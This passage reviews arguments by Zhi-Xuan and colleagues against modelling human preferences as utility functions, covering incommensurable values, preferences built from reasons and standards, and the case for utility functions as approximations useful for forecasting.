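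Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values can't be traded off on a single scale. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. If the two options were exactly tied, offering $100 to move should decide the choice, yet many people would remain just as torn. No utility function can represent this, because it must either score the options as equal or rank one above the other. The paper cites experiments from 2019 and 2023 which found that people have such gaps in their preferences.

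Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences when they need them, from reasons and values such as honesty or beauty. They propose modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs these against one another as far as possible, and then decides. An observer who knew the standards could better predict how someone would judge an unfamiliar option. The proposal is plausible, but the observer would have to infer more from the same choices, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that choices alone may not reveal enough. They suggest using language models to supply part of the meaning of words like "helpful".

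The best defence of utility functions is that they can be useful summaries even if people don't have them in their heads. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept part of this. A utility function is far more compact than a complete list of someone's comparisons and, unlike the list, gives guidance about new options. They call it an approximate representation at best, but an approximation is often enough for forecasting. The planner problem doesn't matter for forecasting either, because every pair that fits the whole policy makes the same predictions. A grocer deciding how much bread to order doesn't need to know whether a shopper buys it out of love, habit or confusion about the price, but a friend who offers to do the shopping does need to know.
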